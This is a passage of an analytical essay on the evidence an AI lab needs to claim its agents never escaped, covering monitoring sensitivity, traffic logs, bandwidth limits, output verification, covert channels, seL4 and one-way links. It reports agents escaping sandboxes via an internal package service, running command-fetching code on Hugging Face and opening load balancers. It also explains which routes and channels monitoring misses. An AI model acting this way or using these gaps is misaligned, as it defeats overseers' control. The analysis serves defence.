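The multiplication also applies well to a lab's monitoring. The system has to record an outgoing connection, a tool has to flag it, and somebody has to recognise what it means. For the port sweep at OpenAI in June, the first two steps worked, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. In a tree that ended at the alarm, this would have counted as a success. Vets avoid part of the problem by following up every positive result until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false, and their calculations depend on this.

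Since a survey can't exclude one infected animal in a large population, vets choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection the survey should be able to detect. Wahlström and colleagues set it at 1% for foxes and found a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the tapeworm at the end of 2009, where "free" meant roughly that fewer than one fox in a hundred had the parasite. When they lowered the design prevalence to 0.05%, the probability fell to 54%. In Finland, it stayed at 98% at that level because experienced biologists there had also been dissecting thousands of voles.

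The study came out on 11 February 2011. That same month, Swedish authorities identified the tapeworm in a fox from the previous year's surveillance. They tested 2,985 more foxes and found three infected, or 0.1%. In *Investigations and actions taken during 2011 due to the first finding*, Wahlström, Lindberg and colleagues (2012) could not tell whether the parasite had arrived recently or had been there for a long time at a low level. They pointed out that, by the rule of three, even a perfect test would need 3,000 foxes to have a 95% chance of detecting a prevalence of 0.1%. Sweden had tested 2,962 before 2010. The earlier result was still correct, since 0.1% is below 1%, but a reader who took "free" to mean that the parasite was absent would have been misled.

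Some authorities now avoid calling a country "free" of a disease. In 2013, EU rules on classical scrapie, a sheep disease, replaced that concept with "negligible risk", as *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains. *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends that every survey with negative findings report the highest prevalence it could have missed. A lab could similarly state the smallest transfer that its search would probably have detected.

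The analogy with a lab is weaker in other respects. A design prevalence of 1% is no use for a claim about weights, because one copy outside the network is enough to make the claim false. An infection also persists and spreads, so next year's survey may find what this year's missed. An outgoing connection may last less than a second, and if the lab kept no record of it, searching the same logs again won't reveal it. Code left running on an outside machine is more like an infection, because a later search may still find it.

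Even when infections persist, repeated clean surveys can't provide certainty, because a new case can arrive between them. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, which examined polio monitoring in Australia, derives the resulting limit on confidence. If each month brings a 2% chance of a new escape, and a monthly search has a 50% chance of detecting an undiscovered one, the probability of an undiscovered escape levels off at about 2%, however many clean months go by.

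The most serious difference from a tapeworm survey is that an agent can pick a route that the monitoring covers poorly. Suppose a lab's monitoring would catch 70% of escapes by direct connection but only 10% of those through an internal service. If agents used both routes equally, the overall sensitivity would be 40%, and a clean search would lower the 5% prior to about 3%. If every escaping agent took the internal service, the sensitivity would be 10%, and a clean search would lower the prior only to about 4.5%. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to hide. The OpenAI agent that used the package service on 9 July, for example, had first tried to connect directly. An agent that tries one route after another may leave records of its failures, which makes it easier to catch, but an agent that was trying to hide would have a reason to avoid those attempts. Unless the lab has good evidence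 about which routes its agents take, it should use the sensitivity of its worst-covered route in the calculation.

### Does a prior for an escape mean anything?

All of these calculations of the probability of an escape need a prior, and a lab has little data to base one on. According to the 2024 veterinary review, it is "almost impossible" to estimate from data how likely a disease is to enter a country that doesn't have it, because there are too few similar cases. The review suggests treating such probabilities as beliefs, which may still have a rational basis. The data on AI agents are worse. The number of known escapes depends on how hard labs have looked, OpenAI has not given Casar the count he asked for, and a rate from hacking tests with reduced safeguards would not apply to ordinary coding work. The lab also has an interest in choosing a low prior.

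A lab can't avoid this by using a neutral prior either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to express no opinion about the reaction rate, and the 95% upper limit on that rate ranges from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which one they choose.

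Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should state an informed prior openly. The old contrast agent was known to cause serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and with a prior centred on that figure, the upper limit for the new agent is 0.11%. They also warn against inflating a number to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, whereas using the researchers' best estimate gave 5.3%. Similarly, a lab that overestimated its monitoring's false-alarm rate out of caution could dismiss a real alarm.

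Any estimate of the chance of an escape also depends on a prior, whether or not it is stated. If a search with 50% sensitivity finds nothing and someone concludes that the chance of an escape is below 1%, they have in effect assumed that it was below about 2% before the search.

The choice of prior matters less when the search is more thorough. Wahlström and colleagues tried lowering their prior probability that the tapeworm was present from 50% to 20%. By the end of 2009 this made no difference, because years of sensitive surveys had outweighed the prior. But in Norway, which did little testing before 2007, the same change raised the probability that the country was free of the tapeworm in those early years from 47–66% to 74–81%. Similarly, if a lab's monitoring had large gaps, any probability it published would depend mostly on the prior.

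A single prior chosen by the lab therefore has little value, but a range of priors is still useful. After a clean search with 90% sensitivity, a reader who initially put the chance of an escape at 1% should lower it to about 0.1%, and one who put it at 50% should lower it to about 9%. The lab can let readers choose their own prior and report the likelihood ratio, which forensic examiners often express in words. To calculate the ratio, the lab needs only the sensitivity, which it can at least partly measure by planting harmless events and counting how many its monitoring detects. For OpenAI's hacking tests, readers have no reason to start with a prior near zero, because agents had already escaped from those tests in July.

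## What can monitoring of outgoing traffic show, and what can it not?

Records of outgoing traffic are the most direct evidence a lab has about whether an agent left its network. Good records can come close to ruling out that the agent sent out a copy of the weights (sense 4), because the weights are so large. They can also rule out direct connections to places the lab had not approved, which is the narrow form of sense 1. They are much weaker evidence about whether an access key or another small secret got out (sense 2), because it fits easily into a permitted connection. They give only hints about whether code is still running on somebody else's machine (sense 3).

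### What the instruments record

Computers send data over a network in packets, and a flow record summarises all the packets in one conversation between two machines. It gives the two addresses, the port numbers (which suggest what kind of service was in use), the times, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction, but none of the content. Flow records take up little space, so a lab can keep them for a long time. If they cover every exit and show no traffic to unapproved addresses, no machine inside connected directly to one. They also rule out sense 4 if the total sent out is too small for a copy of the weights. But if an agent sent 4,000 bytes to an approved site, the flow record would look the same whether or not those bytes included a stolen key.

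Volume alarms use the same counts, and alert someone when a machine sends more than a set amount or more than it usually does. They can work on agents, since unusual data transfers led AISI to discover its July incident. But if an alarm doesn't go off, that rules out only transfers that would have exceeded its threshold. With a threshold of 10 gigabytes a day for each destination, a terabyte could go to one destination over 100 days, or to 100 destinations in one day, without setting it off.

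Name-lookup logs cover an earlier step. A program usually starts with a website's name and has to get the numerical address from a name server. The log records which machine looked up which name, and when. This helps in finding trouble, because a strange name is easier to spot than a strange number. But a clean log doesn't rule out any of the four senses, because a program leaves no entry in the lab's log if it already has the numerical address or uses another name server.

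A filtering proxy makes web requests on behalf of the machines behind it and refuses any request to a destination that isn't on a list. It also logs the requests it refuses, which can reveal that an agent was trying to get out. If a firewall blocks every other exit, every connection went to a destination the lab had chosen, so a clean proxy log is the best of these records for denying sense 1, although it can't exclude sense 2.

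To say anything about sense 2, the lab has to examine content. Full packet capture stores a copy of every packet, so investigators who learn of a stolen key months later can search for it if the traffic was unencrypted. But most web traffic is encrypted, and a capture of it reveals little more than a flow record does. Some proxies therefore decrypt each connection, inspect it, and encrypt it again before passing it on. Some programs refuse to connect through such a proxy, so labs may have to exempt them and leave the content of their traffic uninspected.

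Inspection also fails if the sender has encrypted the data separately. OpenAI reported that during the July intrusion, one workload encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive and uploaded it in parts to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Inspection of that upload would have found only what looked like random bytes. A clean inspection record therefore rules out only readable secrets of the kinds the software can recognise.

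At most, these instruments record the connections that put a program on an outside machine or supply it with instructions. They don't record what the program does there. The script that an agent installed on Hugging Face's servers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset, also on Hugging Face, so this traffic didn't cross OpenAI's boundary. OpenAI's records could only have covered the agents' side of the exchange.

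### Approved destinations and indirect paths

A list of approved destinations is most informative when the lab knows what each destination will do with a request. This is hard to know for sites that host other people's content. An agent that can write to such a site can leave data there for anyone to collect, and some of these sites also run their users' programs.

According to OpenAI's timeline for 26 May, the agents that had permission to use the web cache requested files from Hugging Face at 19:50 UTC and first wrote to the site at 20:04. At 20:49 they set up a program there that could pass requests on to other sites, and five minutes later they used it to send a search to Google. A log of destinations would have listed that request under Hugging Face.

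The cache's log recorded the first write 50 minutes before the Google search. So the useful signal was the agents' switch from reading to writing, which a list of destinations doesn't show. A lab could allow its agents only to read from such sites, but it would have to decrypt the traffic to enforce this, because encrypted reads and writes can look alike in flow records.

Outgoing traffic is also harder to trace to an agent that connects indirectly. When agents reached the internet through OpenAI's package service, the service made the outside connection, so a flow record at the edge of the network would give the service's address as the source. The service also connected to outside sites as part of its normal work. To trace such a connection to an agent, investigators need to match the traffic by time with the service's own log of who requested what. Before the July rebuild, many of OpenAI's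 workloads shared one credential for the service, so investigators couldn't identify the agent behind a request from the account name.

On 9 July, an agent's direct connection from the sandbox was blocked, and the agent then got out through the package service. Anyone who monitored only direct connections from the sandbox would have seen the blocked attempt and concluded that the controls had worked. The service's own outgoing traffic was the better place to look, because a package service needs to contact only a limited number of package sites. The first arbitrary destination in OpenAI's timeline, on 4 June, was a public web relay. If the lab applies a strict list of destinations to each internal service as well as to each sandbox, a request to such a relay either fails or stands out.

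### Traffic that left no record

Monitoring covers only the network exits where the lab has installed it. The lab may have forgotten some exits, or may have agents running on networks it doesn't operate. When Claude reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, the traffic went out through a network that wasn't Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its own internal security was not a contributing factor. If so, its traffic records could have been complete and shown nothing wrong while Claude was breaking into real systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber tests with no internet access by default, to permit only a connection to the model's API, and to check the configuration before every test. Under that arrangement, a connection to any other destination is a violation, whatever its purpose.

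Agents can also create new exits. On 19 July, agents that had gained control of an OpenAI research cluster set up public load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to machines inside. OpenAI says this may have exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure. A monitor at the old exits might not record traffic through a new one, so the lab needs to log both traffic and changes to the network.

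Some traffic records are deleted before anyone needs them. OpenAI's agents first got unpermitted internet access on 26 May, and the alarm that led to the main response came 54 days later. A lab that kept its packet captures for 30 days would have lost the first few weeks. Keeping them longer is expensive, because a connection carrying a steady 1 gigabit per second produces 10.8 terabytes of packets a day. A practical compromise is to keep flow records for a year or more and full captures for days, but the lab would then have only flow records of older events, and those can't exclude sense 2.

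Busy networks often save even more space by sampling. If a monitor keeps each packet with probability 1/N, the chance that it records nothing of a flow with n packets is

P(nothing recorded) = (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

If a monitor samples 1 in 1,000 packets, it misses a 500-packet flow about 61% of the time. Its sensitivity to such a flow is therefore 39% at best, and finding nothing favours no connection by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A 20-packet request is more than enough to send an access key, and the monitor misses it 98% of the time. If an agent makes 100 such requests, the monitor has an 86% chance of recording at least one packet, but on average it records only two of the 2,000, which an investigator could easily overlook.

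Sampling hardly affects a monitor's ability to detect weights leaving the network, because a terabyte fills about 670 million packets and the monitor would keep around 670,000 of them. Sampling was designed to estimate how much traffic goes where, and it does that well. A lab can rely on sampled records to rule out the transfer of a terabyte to an unknown address, but they are almost useless for ruling out the transfer of a key.

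The same arithmetic applies to monitors that read only a sample of what AI models write. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rates at which Anthropic's monitors examined its internal AI traffic, from 100% in one category to 0.02% in another. According to the post, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating took place in a category sampled at 0.2%. If requests are sampled independently at that rate, there is an 18% chance that the monitors examine at least one request from an incident spread over 100 requests.

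### Slowing down a copy of the weights

A lab can slow large transfers as well as watch for them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new security measures. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems to steal the weights undetected. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its network, which any lab would need to know before claiming that an agent never left.

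How much a limit helps depends almost entirely on the size of what is being sent:

| Data | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key, 100 bytes | under 0.001 milliseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 0.8 milliseconds |
| Private archive, 16 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days |

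A rate limit also lets the lab deny sense 4 without inspecting any content. If a limit of 1 megabit per second applied to all of the lab's outgoing traffic for 30 days, at most 324 gigabytes went out. That is too little for a model that takes up a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. However, weights can be stored at lower precision with some loss of quality, and at half a byte per parameter a usable copy of the same model would take up only 250 gigabytes. The lab should therefore compare its total with the smallest copy that would be worth having.

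The limit has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 10 megabits per second, together they could send out a terabyte in 80 seconds.

The delay also helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it in time. OpenAI's agents in July were looking for test answers, not weights, but they had internet access for more than 11 days before the alarm of 19 July. Sending a terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes about nine days.

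Anthropic has kept its bandwidth limits. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it listed them first among ten notable controls and explained that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The August edition lists them again, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have an important exception. By the end of August, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

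According to the February report, these protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not insiders with continuing access to the systems that process weights, or states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. An AI agent can resemble the excluded attackers more closely. OpenAI's agents, for example, started inside the network and found previously unknown flaws. So even if the protections meet their stated goal, a lab can't assume they would stop its own agent.

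An older public scheme, proposed by the research organisation RAND in 2024, also grades protection by the attacker. It has five security levels for model weights. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise them, level one would probably stop amateurs, level three would probably stop cybercrime groups or insider threats, and level four would probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions. Level five could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations. A lab that says its weights are "secure" should specify which attackers they are secure against.

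Keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection would be a stronger protection, and Anthropic suggested in 2025 that this might eventually be necessary. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In another update on 19 October, it reported that it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on physical security to match.

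A lab can't fully isolate the servers that answer customers, or even restrict them to a very slow connection. Rinberg and colleagues note that AI companies often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A limit of 10 megabits per second allows only 108 gigabytes a day. So a lab has to permit enough outgoing text to carry a copy of the weights over days or weeks.

### Checking that the text came from the model

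Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to limit how much an attacker could smuggle out in that text. They assume that the attacker controls the server that runs the model and can hide pieces of the weights in its replies. Their defence relies on a model's replies being almost entirely reproducible. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with a trusted copy of the model can use the same seed to check which token the first server should have chosen.

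The match isn't perfect, because small rounding differences between runs sometimes change the result. In the researchers' experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens, called "branching points". An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in these legitimate variations. If the checking server would accept n different tokens at some position, the attacker can send log₂(n) bits there, so one acceptable token allows no hidden data and two allow one bit. Without any checking, a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would allow 17 bits at every position.

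Adding up these bits gives an upper bound that holds however the attacker encodes the data. The researchers measured this bound on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity. This would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

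The paper gives two different false-positive rates. The rate is below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. For a company that produces billions of tokens a day, the difference would matter a great deal to whoever investigates the alarms. The researchers also warn that an attacker might find prompts with unusually many branching points. They tested ordinary conversations, so the measured figure may be too optimistic for an attacker who can choose the prompts.

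The guarantee also requires that the checking server is uncompromised, that nobody can alter the log of prompts, replies and seeds unnoticed, and that the attacker cannot predict which replies the lab will check. The replies must also be the only way out. OpenAI's agents broke a similar condition when they turned the package service into a route to the internet.

The method tests only whether the model really produced the text, which is its most important limitation for claims about agents. If an agent puts an access key into a web request, the check will pass it because the model did produce that text. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme gives no protection if a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Output verification can therefore support a denial that someone used a compromised server to smuggle out the weights, but not a denial of senses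 1 or 3 or of the loss of a small secret.

Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has started to implement the idea. Its October roadmap update describes a prototype on its production systems that checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also added digital signatures to all of its internal token traffic to make alterations detectable. The signatures had already revealed one rare, harmless fault, which is a small sign that they work. The company has not reported how often the prototype would detect a deliberate attempt.

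### OpenAI's new network controls

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI announced changes that address many of the gaps its agents had used. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some workflows need. Two separate layers restrict where they can connect, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services they can still use. It will monitor approved connections for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the company also plans to control access to weights.

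These changes would make a future denial of sense 1 much easier to support. If high-risk workloads have no route out except the cached service, investigators can treat any other outside connection as a breach, and they have fewer logs to search. Agents gained administrator control of a whole cluster in July, so it matters whether someone with that control could switch off both layers of restrictions. OpenAI describes the layers as independent, and it can test whether they are.

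OpenAI also plans to run automated probes to check regularly whether the controls work. These may be the most valuable part of the plan for a claim about escapes, because they would measure the monitoring's sensitivity. OpenAI's August description of the controls omits any such measurements, as well as how much of the traffic the monitoring covers and how long the records are kept. Much of the description covers work in progress, with outbound access "being restricted". A future claim would therefore need to include the date each control took effect on each cluster. The new controls can't improve the evidence about May or June.

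OpenAI's wording suggests that the cached service will give high-risk workloads only stored copies of web pages, in which case their requests need not leave the network. But the company may let other research workloads use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. The agents that wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May also had permission to use a web cache. For any workload with live access, OpenAI would still have to find out what the agents sent and to whom the approved sites might have passed it on.

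## Can hidden channels be ruled out?

A lab can't rule out every hidden channel in a system as complicated as its own network, but it can often show that the channels it knows about are far too slow to carry the weights. A hidden channel, also called a covert channel, passes information through something not meant for communication, such as the time a shared machine takes to respond. Traffic monitoring may miss a covert channel because any connections involved can look ordinary.

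### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but there will usually be no sign of a leak.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He thought this would work but was "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. His more practical rule was that any program the confined one calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. OpenAI's package service, which sandboxed agents could call, was neither trustworthy nor confined. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, which rules out most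 agents that save notes.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can write to storage that somebody else reads later. It can hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services, which the program's owner has to see. Or it can use what Lampson called covert channels, which aren't meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. An agent's finished work is most like the bill, because its code or report has to leave the sandbox to be useful and may contain more than its readers notice.

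Lampson believed that an operating system could block all these channels if somebody first listed them. But he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list was just the examples he could think of. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information the covert channels could carry.

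### Storage channels, timing channels and noninterference

The US Department of Defense took up that alternative in its 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers, usually called the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to mean any channel through which a program can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one program writes something, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program changes how it uses a shared resource, and another detects the resulting change in response time.

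In the official guidance, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) sees no fundamental difference between storage and timing channels. The distinction still matters to an investigator, because a system can often log what programs write to storage, while logging the use of some timing channels is impractical. Closing timing channels also reduces performance more. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing Lampson's covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", whereas Lampson's other two kinds of channel could be closed with little penalty.

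As with exfiltration, whether a channel counts as covert depends on what the lab had allowed. OpenAI's agents improvised a message board, which was a covert storage channel by the Orange Book's definition only because OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

Covert channels exist even in systems with an apparently airtight policy on who may read which file, because programs also get information from other sources, including the error messages they receive when denied access (Millen 1987). In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter property called noninterference, which requires that one party's actions not affect what another can observe.

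Suppose X is an agent and Y is an observer outside the network. Let w be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from Y, and let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Y(w) is the output that Y receives in response to its last input. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

The observer then sees exactly what it would have seen if the agent had done nothing. Because w can be of any length, the definition also covers effects that appear only after a long delay.

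A lab needs a proof to establish noninterference, because the definition covers every possible run of the system and logs record only the runs that occurred. Checking every sequence of inputs would be impossible, but Goguen and Meseguer showed in 1984 that checking single steps is enough. The property holds for all sequences if no input from X ever changes the system in a way that Y could notice, immediately or later.

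A useful agent will nearly always fail this test if the observer can see the results of its work. For example, if the lab publishes code that an agent wrote, the agent has changed what outsiders observe. The lab can still aim for noninterference everywhere except at one approved exit, and examine what goes through that exit.

### How well do searches find channels?

An evaluator following the Orange Book begins by looking for resources programs share. One common method uses a table with a row for each operation a program can request and a column for each item of shared information. The evaluator marks which operations can read or change each item, then adds indirect cases, where an operation reads an item that depends on another item. If one program can change an item and another can read it, the item is a potential channel. The evaluator still has to work out whether a program could use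 the channel in practice, and whether the policy allows the flow anyway.

In several tests that Gligor describes, such methods missed a lot. In one comparison, evaluators applied the table method to the manuals of Secure Xenix, a Unix-type operating system, and checked the result against an automated analysis of the source code. The search of the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one item of shared information and a third for another. Searching the source code by hand was more thorough but took two programmer-years.

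The automated tools of the time also raised many false alarms. An analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP system found 68 information flows that it couldn't prove legal, but only 14 of them led to covert channels, so 79% were false alarms. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of them were false.

None of these tests measured what share of all channels a search would find, because nobody had a complete list to compare with. The Xenix comparison treated the source-code analysis as the right answer, but source code doesn't reveal channels in the hardware. The comparison also covered only three items in one part of the system.

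Detecting a channel while somebody is using it is even harder, because the same operation can serve ordinary work or carry a signal, and the log entry may be identical in both cases. Gligor adds that auditors generally can't discover what a channel leaked, because the sender can encrypt the information first, and that they generally can't even tell real information from noise.

False alarms are a bigger problem in live monitoring because there is so much ordinary activity. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary connections, a lab with a million connections a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. Staff would have to ignore most of them or make the detector less sensitive.

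A high detection rate in a published test would not rule out hidden channels either. Researchers measure the rate by running a channel they already know about and counting how often the detector flags it, so the result applies only to that channel, at that speed, against that background of ordinary activity. If an unknown channel uses a resource the detector doesn't monitor, the detector will miss it. A lab can fairly say that it looked for certain kinds of channel and would probably have found them, but it shouldn't apply that rate to covert channels in general.

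### How much could a channel carry?

Once evaluators have found a channel, they estimate its capacity, the highest rate at which it could carry information without errors. If N(t) is the number of different messages that a sender could complete in time t, the capacity in bits per second is the limit, as t becomes very large, of

log₂ N(t) / t

If every bit takes 20 milliseconds to send, a sender can choose among 2⁵⁰ messages in one second, so the channel's capacity is 50 bits per second. Gligor gives capacities of about 48 bits per second for one storage channel in Secure Xenix and about half a bit per second for another. These figures are meant to be worst cases, so evaluators assume that no other program interferes and that the sender and receiver lose no time coordinating. Evaluators have to measure again on new hardware, because a faster computer usually makes the channel faster.

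The evaluator then has three options. The first is to remove the channel, usually by giving each program its own share of a resource, but this can waste a lot of capacity. If it wastes too much, the designers can slow the channel down by adding delays or random variation. One such method, which makes the timing information available to a program less precise, slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. The third option is to leave the channel open and log its use. The Orange Book required systems to be able to log the use of storage channels, but it didn't require anyone to switch the logging on.

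*A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a capacity above 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It considers channels below 1 bit per second "acceptable in most application environments", and recommends that systems be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. According to Gligor, the lower limits are "not justified based on any specific policy", and the right limit depends on what the system has to protect.

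In one of Gligor's examples, a system holds 10,000 satellite images and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold. In an hour the channel could leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very probably detect an hour of use, so he considers the threat negligible. In the other, a system produces 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

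For an AI lab, the weights are like the satellite images, only much larger, and access keys are like the encryption keys:

| Data | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key, 256 bits | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Private archive, 16 megabytes | 41 years | 4 years | 15 days |
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

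A limit of 1 bit per second is therefore excellent evidence that the weights did not leave through the channels it covers, but almost no evidence that a key didn't. No limit above zero can support the claim that no information left, because even one bit could be enough for someone outside to learn whether a test had succeeded.

The relevant figure is the total bandwidth across all of the lab's channels, as with bandwidth limits at the network edge. The Orange Book did not instruct evaluators to consider how a sender could use several channels at once, though Gligor thought they should.

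The large margin for weights also makes it less important to find every channel. Sending out a terabyte within a year would take about 250,000 bits per second, or 2,500 times the "high" threshold, so a lab would have to overlook either one extremely fast channel or a huge number of slow ones. A key, however, could leak through a single slow channel. To be sure that a 256-bit key did not leak during a year, a lab would need to limit the combined capacity of all its channels to one bit every 34 hours, and no lab is likely to be able to show that it has. It would do better to keep keys away from agents where possible and to frequently replace the keys that agents can access.

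These limits describe how much a channel could carry, but a leak also needs a receiver that can observe and decode the signal. An agent with nobody cooperating outside may have no use for a covert channel. This is less reassuring if other agents have already left code running on outside machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because that code could act as the receiver.

### What has been proved about seL4

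For a small enough system, researchers can prove that whole classes of channel do not exist. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C code, with every step checked by computer. This means that if an administrator divides the system into partitions and specifies which may send information to which, the kernel allows no other flows through storage.

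The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious and working together, and that it knows the code and configuration of the whole system. This makes the proof well suited to a claim about AI agents. If its assumptions are true, an agent can't use a storage channel that the proof has excluded, whatever the agent wants and however clever it is.

Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. The system must have one processor, and its devices must not have direct access to memory. The proof applies only after the partitions are set up, so the administrator must set them up correctly. The proof also excludes timing channels, which the researchers thought nobody could completely eliminate on modern commodity hardware.

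Work on seL4 in 2026 has extended the proofs and found faults outside them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Proofcraft has completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors. It also announces release 17.0.0, which fixed faults in versions of the kernel without proofs and in code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of them. The faults don't contradict the proofs, but a lab using the kernel would have been exposed to any that affected its configuration. Before relying on a proof, the lab has to check that the proof covers its kernel version and hardware.

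Timing channels remain the largest gap. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, calls them "the last, fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems" in *Time Protection*. Programs that take turns on a processor also share its caches, small stores of recently used data, so one program's use of a cache can affect how fast another runs. The group's solution gives each program its own part of a cache where possible, clears whatever is still shared, and makes every switch between programs take a fixed time. But the group has found that complete protection is "not possible on present hardware", so it is also working with chip designers on new processor instructions.

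*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* gives a precise, computer-checked definition of such protection and proves that a generic model of an operating system meets it. The proof for seL4 itself was ongoing in September, according to *Where are we with time protection* (Sison, 2026). The group had to rethink its original plan, which had caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs.

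A proof about seL4 doesn't extend to a lab's whole computing cluster, which has many processors and ordinary operating systems. It is more realistic to use seL4 on a small machine between the cluster and the outside world, where a proof would cover the point that matters most. According to the seL4 Foundation, a company called Neutrality is building a cloud hosting platform on seL4 that is meant to provide a mathematical proof that customers' workloads are isolated from each other. If it succeeds, a lab could run agents there with much better evidence of separation than an ordinary cloud can offer, though the lab would still have to account for any connection it gave them.

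### One-way links and physical isolation

The strongest evidence comes from a network that has no way to send anything out. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, typically because one end can only transmit and the other can only receive. If it points inwards, the lab can send tasks and software to its agents, but they can't use the link to reply. The lab then doesn't need to estimate how likely a monitor was to notice an outgoing transfer over that link.

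It is harder to get the same result in software. Receivers usually send some response, even if only to confirm that a message arrived, and that response can carry information back. For this reason, Murray and colleagues had to forbid several kinds of communication between partitions. In his September talk, Sison compared ways of making communication in seL4 one-way, with no timing channel in the other direction. Copying data between separate areas of memory worked but added about 19–34% overhead to handling each block of memory. A method meant to clear the shared cache still leaked information. His group is now adding hardware support and has yet to prove that the result is secure.

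A diode is good evidence only if it was the agents' only connection. The lab would need to show that there was no maintenance link, wireless device or second network card, and that nobody added one during the period in question. An inspector can check this directly, which is much easier than searching software for unknown channels. But "no internet access" is a weaker condition than physical isolation, because an internal service may still be connected to the internet, as OpenAI's was.

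Complete physical isolation removes even the inward link. Isolated machines still give off signals, which researchers have studied, so the lab also has to control which people and devices come near the machines.

Somebody will eventually want the agents' results. A person may carry them out on a disk, or a second one-way link may send them to a machine where staff can inspect them. Like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, these results can hide information, and they can carry much more than a few bits per second. The isolation ensures that everything the agents send out goes through one place, but the lab must then rely on people or software to recognise any secrets in it.

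## How often do data-loss-prevention tools miss?

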